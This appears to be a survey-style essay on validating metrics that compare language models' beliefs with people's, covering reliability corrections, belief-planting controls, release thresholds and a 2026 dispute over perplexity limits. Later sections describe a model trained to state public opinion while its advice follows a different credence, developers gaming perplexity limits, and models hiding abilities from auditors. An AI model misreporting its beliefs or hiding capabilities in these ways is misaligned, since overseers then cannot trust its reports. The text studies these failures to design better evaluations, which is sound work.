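The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists the other rules. Two measures of the same quality should correlate with each other more strongly than either does with a measure of a different quality, even one that uses the same method.

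Here, the two measures of closeness correlate at 0.40. That is well above the 0.10 correlation between closeness measured by one method and accuracy measured by the other, but only slightly above the 0.35 correlation between closeness and accuracy when both are measured by multiple choice. The difference between 0.35 and 0.10 suggests that some models are better at multiple-choice questions, which raises their scores for both closeness and accuracy. If the two measures of closeness had correlated at only 0.20, the multiple-choice metric would have failed.

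Noise lowers all these correlations, and some more than others. The standard correction is

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For the two measures of closeness, this gives 0.40 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.40 / 0.72, or about 0.56. For closeness and accuracy by multiple choice, it gives 0.35 / √(0.81 × 0.90), or about 0.41. The metric now passes by a wider margin, because noise in the written measure had lowered the measured agreement between the two measures of closeness. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives the same formula for the match between a model's answers and people's.

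The corrected correlation estimates how closely two qualities are related, not how well the current metric works, because anyone using the metric still gets noisy scores. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, so it can't remove a bias that affects both, such as a model's tendency to choose the first option. Nor does it reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. With 40 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.10 to 0.63, so the data can't reliably distinguish 0.40 from 0.35. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

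The formula also helps researchers interpret a correlation near zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures which questions each model answers differently when the prompt includes irrelevant text. The reliabilities were at least 0.75 on one benchmark, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were close to zero, so irrelevant text does affect different models on different questions.

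Researchers could test whether verbal style affects the scores by adding a third quality to the table, such as the number of hedges per answer. If closeness measured from written answers correlates more strongly with hedging than with closeness measured by multiple choice, the readers are probably scoring tone.

### What real comparisons have found

*EviDial* (2026) uses a table of this kind to compare five procedures for deciding which of nine depression symptoms have enough evidence to be assessed. Correlations averaged 0.74 for the same symptom under different procedures and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same procedure. According to the paper, this doesn't by itself confirm construct validity, since all five procedures could share a mistake. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two automated ways of drawing up psychological profiles clearly failed the test, with an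 average correlation of only 0.06 between their scores for the same trait.

AI benchmarks often do badly on such tests too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. Some of them may be invalid, or their makers may mean different things by a word such as "bias". Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated with each other as strongly as tests of the same capability did.

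BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model. A metric of epistemic alignment could just as easily end up measuring reasoning, especially if models have to work out what a described group would say. Desai and colleagues also found cases where benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same quality.

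Measures can also look interchangeable because the researcher compares them on the wrong score. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence stated in words, agreement between ten sampled answers, and a probe of internal activity. The calibration errors of these three measures over all the available questions were 3.6, 4.3 and 3.7 percentage points, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

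The researchers then compared how well the three signals separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score called resolution. After answers are grouped by confidence, resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, weighted by group size. If 28% of answers are right in every group, the resolution is 0. If there are two groups of equal size, with 50% right in one and 6% in the other, it is 0.048.

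| Signal, on the same 842 questions | Calibration error, in points | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 3.7 | 0.032 |
| Internal probe | 5.0 | 0.052 |
| Agreement between samples | 7.0 | 0.064 |

On these matched questions, confidence expressed in words had the best calibration but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between samples had twice its resolution. Confidence in words was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the overall share of right answers. The models have at most 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But whichever model is tested, similar average errors don't show that two measures agree. The same limit applies to the calibration gap between models and readers.

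Pooling different subjects can also create false agreement. Across all questions, confidence stated in words and the internal probe had a correlation of only 0.09. It rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for every model and question set, mostly because both signals then reflected which sets were hard. A researcher validating a metric of epistemic alignment should therefore also calculate correlations within each subject.

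### Checking scores against behaviour

In Jung and colleagues' study, scores on the different questionnaires correlated roughly as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and two other predicted correlations were 0.43 and −0.37. With 17 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero on the usual two-sided test.

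The questionnaires were much worse at predicting behaviour. The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people on moral dilemmas. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm". Direct questions about sexism may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. The tasks are also imperfect criteria, since stereotyped words in letters are only one sign of sexism.

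Contreras tested whether questionnaires fail on language models because psychologists designed them for people. The study instead gave 25 models questions about habits specific to language models. The questions formed five consistent scales, and 151 people rated the models' behavior in a sample of open-ended answers. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and these ratings was 0.09.

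Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain most of this disagreement. People's ratings of how guarded the models were had the highest reliability of the five, at 0.62, but correlated at −0.14 with the models' own reports. Only wordiness showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, or 0.71 after correction. The interval around the uncorrected figure ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this agreement could be due to chance.

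Contreras also had three language models rate the answers. Their ratings of how responsive the answering models were to users had a correlation of 0.53 with those models' own reports, compared with 0.18 for human ratings. The difference was significant in a single test (*p* = 0.04), so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, researchers who use a language model to score how sure an answer sounds should check those scores against human ratings, because two automated measures can agree with each other but not with people.

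Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked at when self-reports do predict behaviour. They tested 11 models on four tasks and compared broad personality questions with questions about the behaviour in each task. The table shows the average correlations between answers to the task-specific questions and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
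|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken majority | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did better, with an average correlation of 0.40 over the first three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues exclude the fourth task, where the correlation was negative. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. They treat the negative correlation as what theory predicts, because people who try hardest to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. This explanation may be right, but counting a negative correlation as success on one task and a positive one as success on the others makes the test harder to fail.

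Putting a model's answers and its tasks in separate conversations rules out the simpler explanation that the model acts in line with an answer still in its context. With separate conversations, the link between answers and actions disappeared for agreeing with a majority, but most of it remained for honesty. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks.

Most of these questionnaires measure attitudes and habits, so their near-zero correlations may not hold for factual beliefs. The honesty task comes closest to a belief metric, and it gave the best result. Smolin and Wilder also found that strong models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions about the same cases. The design of the tests still applies to belief metrics. Consistent answers don't prove validity, the behaviour should concern the same claim as the question, and researchers should elicit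 the two in separate conversations.

### Planting a known belief

In all the tests so far, researchers don't know what the model believes. In a positive control, they give a model a known belief and check whether the metric detects it.

Wu and colleagues tested a questionnaire meant to measure beliefs about the self. They trained six versions of each of ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version's reactions reflected a different belief, such as being worthless or being capable, but rarely named it. The researchers then gave the models the questionnaire, which describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer.

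The key results come from kinds of questions that the training didn't include, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. Before training, models chose the reply matching any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

A rise alone could have several causes, so Wu and colleagues added controls:

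- Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift.
- Removing questions that resembled the training material changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points.
- General negativity or positivity explained only part of the shift. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, models chose the trained one 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The questionnaire didn't always identify the right belief. Models trained to believe they were unlovable moved further towards "worthless" (13.7 points) than towards "unlovable" (9.5 points). The clinicians had also confused these two more often than any other negative pair. Standard self-report scales did worse, because they separated negative trained beliefs from positive ones but didn't distinguish between beliefs about worth, connection and competence. The positive control therefore showed which measure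 was more specific, which a reliability check can't do.

The researchers also tried a shorter version of the questionnaire on 515 Chinese adults. The number of negative replies had a reliability of 0.91 and correlated −0.56 with self-esteem and 0.51 with symptoms of depression. But people who chose one negative belief in one kind of question were hardly more likely to choose the same belief in another kind than a different negative one (the correlations differed by only 0.01). The questionnaire therefore measures negativity well in people, but there is little evidence that it separates one negative belief from another.

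Training can also teach a model to prefer certain phrases without giving it a belief. This may have happened in one model that Wu and colleagues tested. When they subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral prompt, the model's shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others. However, the training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to believe they were capable, on factual questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to answer.

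For epistemic alignment, researchers could train copies of a model on reports that make it seem 20%, 50% or 80% likely that a dam will flood nearby farms, then ask the copies questions that the reports don't answer directly, such as whether a farmer there should move livestock. A good metric would rank the copies correctly by how close their beliefs are to people's, and roughly recover the distances. Two more copies would serve as controls, one trained on neutral text about dams and the other only to hedge more. If either control's score changed much, the metric would be responding to something other than belief.

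Researchers can also run a control without training a model. They can feed real survey answers into the metric as if a model had given them, then change a known share of the answers. This tests the comparison formula and the sample size, but not the method of reading a model's beliefs.

### Separating closeness from model size

Larger models tend to do better at many things, so two unrelated metrics can correlate just because both follow size. Suppose two metrics of closeness to human beliefs have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

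(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.22

Most of their apparent agreement therefore came from size. If each correlated only 0.30 with size, the remaining correlation would be 0.45.

Latent-factor models extend this idea to many scores at once. They assume that a few hidden qualities, called factors, produce the scores:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* contains its levels of the hidden qualities (the factors), *L* is how strongly each score depends on each factor, and *e* is noise and anything peculiar to one test. If the metrics are valid, the scores for closeness to human beliefs would depend strongly on one factor, and scores for other things would depend on it weakly.

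Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds model size to the equation:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*

where *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is the effect of size on each quality, and *u* is what size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can then differ in *u*, which is the part a metric of epistemic alignment would need to capture.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. Without model size included, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor rose with model size, and Kearns argues that it was mostly a proxy for size. The new version includes size and also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve. With those changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

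The large factor seems to have split because the scores were transformed, not because size was included. With the transformed scores and no size in the equation, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three new factors also still rose with size, which explained 38% to 55% of the variation in each. Kearns's model predicted results on a left-out task with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). The approach is a promising way to test whether metrics share a quality other than size, but this study doesn't show that it isolates one.

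Removing the effect of size can also remove real differences in how well models match people's beliefs. Larger models may match them better because they have learned more about the world, and a valid metric should detect that. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is cleaner because both have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain any difference between their scores.

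## Using a metric in training and deployment decisions

Once researchers have shown that a metric is reliable and valid, they can use it to describe a model, for example by reporting that the model's credences differ from the American public's by 0.15 on average. Such a description needs a named reference group, a date and a margin of error. A small error in the number does little harm, and researchers can correct it later.

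A release decision requires more of a metric, because it depends on a prediction about what will happen to the people who use the model. The figure of 0.15 could be accurate and still not help predict it. Using the metric as a training target requires the most, because training can raise the score through changes that have nothing to do with beliefs.

### What a release decision has to predict

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome that matters outside the test. A metric of epistemic alignment should forecast at least one of these outcomes:

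- misplaced reliance, where users act on wrong answers that they should have checked
- undetected errors, which remain in finished work after a person has reviewed it
- shifts in users' beliefs, especially away from the truth, after weeks of using the model

Like shared mistakes, closeness to human beliefs could make these outcomes either better or worse.

Developers already tie some tests of dangerous capabilities to release decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers state in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk. In one kind of test, novices simulate the steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and researchers measure how much access raises the success rate.

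A study of a belief metric could use a similar design. Suppose researchers score 40 models for closeness to the public's beliefs, then publish the scores and their planned analysis before recruiting anyone. They randomly assign 200 people to each model and another 1,000 to a search engine without AI. Everyone answers 20 factual questions and earns money for right answers. Those with a model can accept its answer, reject it, or spend time looking up the answer themselves.

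The researchers choose each model's questions so that exactly five of its 20 answers are wrong, which prevents differences in accuracy from explaining the results. The people with only a search engine answer questions from every model's set, to show whether some sets are harder. The main outcome, fixed in advance, is the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept without checking. Participants also write and review a short report, and the researchers count the errors that remain. Participants state their credences in a set of claims before the study and again after four weeks of using the model or the search engine.

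The number of models limits what such a study can show. If the correlation between closeness and the main outcome is 0.60 across 40 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.77. With 12 models, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, however many people take part. The researchers should also check whether adding closeness improves a forecast based on each model's calibration and size, which are easier to measure.

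Even if a model's closeness to human beliefs predicts an outcome well, changing its closeness might not change that outcome. Researchers could test this by comparing two equally accurate versions of a model that differ in closeness. If each person judges one wrong answer, and people accept 30% of one version's wrong answers and 40% of the other's, the study would need about 350 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

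### Choosing a threshold

Suppose 20 of 100 models are harmful, meaning their users accept more wrong answers than a regulator considers tolerable. A test flags 80% of the harmful models and 10% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Pass the test | 4 | 72 | 76 |

About 5% of the models that pass are harmful (4 of 76), and a third of those that fail are harmless (8 of 24). These shares depend on how common harmful models are. If only 5 of the 100 models were harmful, the same test would fail about 14, and about 10 of those would be harmless.

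Whether the test is worth using depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *h* be the loss from releasing a harmful model and *w* the loss from withholding a harmless one. In the original example, the total loss is 4*h* + 8*w* with the test, 20*h* if every model is released, and 80*w* if every model is withheld. The test therefore gives the smallest loss of the three if *w* is less than twice *h* and *h* is less than 18 times *w*.

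A stricter threshold might catch 19 of the 20 harmful models but also block 32 harmless ones. The total loss would be *h* + 32*w*, which is an improvement only if *h* is more than eight times *w*. The metric doesn't measure how bad each mistake is, so whoever sets the threshold should publish the values of *h* and *w* they assumed.

The error rates are also uncertain. If researchers estimated the 80% from 20 harmful models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The estimate will be too optimistic if they chose the threshold that worked best on those same models, so they need to test it on new ones. Once a regulator enforces the threshold, nobody sees how the models that failed would have behaved if deployed. Researchers can keep checking whether any of them are harmless by testing some in controlled studies.

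### What training on human answers does

Several research groups have trained models to match human response distributions, or corrected the models' answers afterwards. This usually brings the answers closer to people's, but much of the improvement may come from general adjustments that require little knowledge of what people think.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, reward a model for being as unsure as a group of annotators is divided. Between three and six annotators had judged whether each text was sarcastic, positive or offensive. The model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. One part of its reward is

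reward = 1 − |*m* − *h*|

where *m* is the model's probability for a label and *h* is the share of annotators who chose it. If four of five annotators call a post offensive, a model that calls it offensive with 0.95 confidence earns 0.85, and one with 0.80 confidence earns the full 1. Another language model scores the reasons, including how well they identify what people might disagree about.

The table shows results for Qwen-3 8B on sarcasm. Distance is the average of |*m* − *h*|, and the correlation is between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares.

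| Training | Labels right | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.423 | 0.34 |
| Majority labels only | 84.4% | 0.216 | 0.61 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 84.0% | 0.158 | 0.66 |
| Full method, with the reward | 85.6% | 0.146 | 0.70 |
| Full method, but trained on offensive posts | 74.9% | 0.265 | 0.35 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary training on the majority labels, and the full method improves slightly on training with labels, reasons and confidence. The last row shows transfer to a new task, where the distance is more than a third lower than without training but the correlation is almost unchanged. In the other direction, from sarcasm to offensive posts, the distance fell from 0.269 to 0.228, but the correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.53.

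About 75% of the texts in the sarcasm dataset are not sarcastic, so a model could get about that share of the labels right, and reduce its distance from the annotators, just by answering "not sarcastic" more often. The model may therefore not have learned which unfamiliar texts divide people.

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) correct a model's answers without changing the model. They fit a regression that takes the percentage a model gives to one answer option and returns a corrected percentage, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. They tested this with 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, using a version of the alignment score where 100 is a perfect match. The correction raised the score in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain across all settings was 16.3 points. One to ten human response distributions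 were usually enough to fit the regression.

The correction needs so little data because it learns a very general rule. Its only input is a percentage, so it can't account for what the question is about. The World Values Survey results suggest that its output sometimes didn't depend on the model's answers at all. Kambhatla and colleagues report 15 corrected scores for prompts that named no group, from five models and three ways of collecting answers. Nine of the 15 scores, from four different models, were exactly 80.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every option the same share, in which case 80.3 is the score of an even split.

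The correction also raised scores for some groups and lowered them for others. On a survey about science and health, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. A pollster could use the corrected figures, but they are little help in deciding whether to release the model, because its users would still get the uncorrected answers.

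Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70% of the OpinionQA questions. On the remaining questions, its average Wasserstein distance from the public was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. But making a single adjustment to the concentration of all the original model's answers lowered the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement didn't require teaching the model anything about particular questions.

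Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The distance fell for nearly every pair of topics. Some of the largest improvements came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions. Jo concludes that the gains depend on how closely the topics are related. That may explain the largest gains, but making an overconfident model less confident would help on every topic, and Jo didn't compare these results with the single adjustment.

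Training had side effects too. After training on the survey answers, the model did worse in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo shows from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A version trained on *Family Feud* answers did better on that test but cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A larger model might not have these problems, but developers should check for them whenever they train on human answers.

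The fine-tuning experiment by Czolgowski and Iyasele shows how an average can hide harm to particular groups. On a question about God, training Bielik on five American groups moved it closer to them and to Slovaks, but much further from Chinese respondents. The average change across the 58 non-target groups was not statistically significant, because gains for some groups partly cancelled losses for others.

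The same procedure backfired on Qwen3-4B, which Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on 1,003 answers from the five Chinese groups it matched worst. Its distance from those groups rose by 13.9% on average and from other Chinese groups by 27.6%, while its distance from Americans fell by 13.5%. In both models, training seems to have pushed answers about the importance of God upwards for nearly everyone, which improves the match with religious reference groups but worsens it with others.

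Qwen may have failed because of its smaller size, its earlier training or its worse starting point, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The training data may also have contributed. The metric compares whole distributions of answers, but the data contained only each group's most common answer to each question, so neither model learned how opinions within a group vary.

### How a target stops measuring belief

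According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it did before. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a dam will flood nearby farms, while people's average credence is 0.6. A developer uses the formula from Lu and colleagues to reward the model for stating a probability close to people's average. The model gets a reward of 0.7 for stating 0.9 and 1 for stating 0.6.

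The model can earn the full reward either by lowering its credence to 0.6 or by keeping its credence of 0.9 and learning to state what people would say whenever someone asks for a probability. The second route may be easier, because language models can already predict people's answers fairly well, and the rest of their training often rewards accuracy.

A farmer then asks this model whether to move some livestock, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 0.75. A model with a credence of 0.6 would advise against it, but this one still advises moving them, despite its perfect closeness score. If the farmer asks for the probability instead, the model answers 0.6, which is not the figure behind its advice. This mismatch needn't involve intent to deceive, since the model may have learned to treat questions about probability as questions about public opinion.

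Jo's experiment offers some evidence that training can change one kind of answer without changing others. The training moved the model's multiple-choice answers towards the public's, but Jo saw no difference in its free-form answers, including those on the death penalty and universal healthcare. The comparison was informal and used eight prompts. The result isn't surprising, because the training rewarded only the choice of a letter. None of these four studies tested whether training changed the decisions a model makes or recommends.

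Developers can also make a metric misleading without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they have 20 versions, all with a true distance of 0.15 from people, and the measurement is typically off by 0.02. If they measure each version once and pick the one with the lowest measured distance, that distance will be about 0.11 on average. Measuring the chosen version again would give about 0.15.

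### Keeping some evidence out of training

Developers who use a belief metric as a training target need to test the model on data left out of training. They usually hold out some questions, but they should also hold out whole topics and whole groups of people. After training, the language model Bielik did better on a held-out question for the groups it was trained on, but worse for other groups.

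Evaluators should also keep the topics of test questions secret, not just the wording. *How to game the METR plot* makes this point about METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The task topics are public, so a developer can raise a model's score by training on similar tasks, sometimes without meaning to.

The most direct way to check for the problem in the dam example is to leave at least one elicitation method out of training. Developers could train on stated probabilities, then infer the model's credences from bets and advice in separate conversations. If the model's distance from people falls from 0.30 to 0.05 on stated probabilities but only to 0.28 on credences inferred from bets, the training has mostly changed what the model reports.

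A separate metric, such as the share of wrong answers that users accept, can show whether the improvement matters outside the test. Developers must not train on this metric or use it to choose between versions, because repeated selection would turn it into a target as well. An outside organisation could run it and tell the developer only whether the final model passed.

Developers also need fresh human data. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that a correction based on an old survey may no longer reflect what people think. Published survey results can end up in a model's training text, which lets the model repeat them from memory. Developers can avoid both problems by asking new respondents new questions after training has finished.

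The training results suggest that researchers should also compare a method with an even split and with a single adjustment to the model's overall confidence before crediting it with teaching the model what people believe. These comparisons require almost no extra work.

### The dispute over perplexity

A dispute in late 2026 shows how these problems arise when a measure is meant to govern decisions. It concerns capability, not belief. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text:

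perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ_t ln *q*_t)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and *q*_t is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is always 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and developers often report its logarithm, called the loss. A model could predict text about dams extremely well without sharing anyone's beliefs about whether a dam will flood.

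Under the proposal, developers would agree not to train models beyond certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's own figures, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks.

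The first drawback is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit could even stop a less capable model first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

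The other drawbacks Kaplan sees, as 凤凰网 summarises them, concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside for them. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't behave as people intend.

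Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for those models, particularly if a limit gave developers a reason to improve everything other than perplexity.

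Comparisons between companies are difficult too, because perplexity scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, argue mathematically that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models.

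*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this, but they might miss subtler tricks or find it unclear what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because they expect someone to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard.

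The two companies disagree less than they appear to, since Pachocki and Kaplan both propose using perplexity alongside other measurements. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan also wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

The first objection also applies to belief metrics. Later training can change a model's answers, so a developer who wants to know what users will hear has to score the finished system, including any instructions and search tools. A required level of closeness would also give developers an incentive to cheat by making a model's beliefs look more like people's than they are, whereas the incentive under a perplexity limit is to make a capable model look weak.

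Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. Auditors of a belief metric could similarly train a copy of the model briefly to win bets on claims with known answers, then offer it bets on the dam. If the original gave the chance of a flood as 0.6 but the copy quickly starts betting as if it were 0.9, the original was probably reporting what people think.
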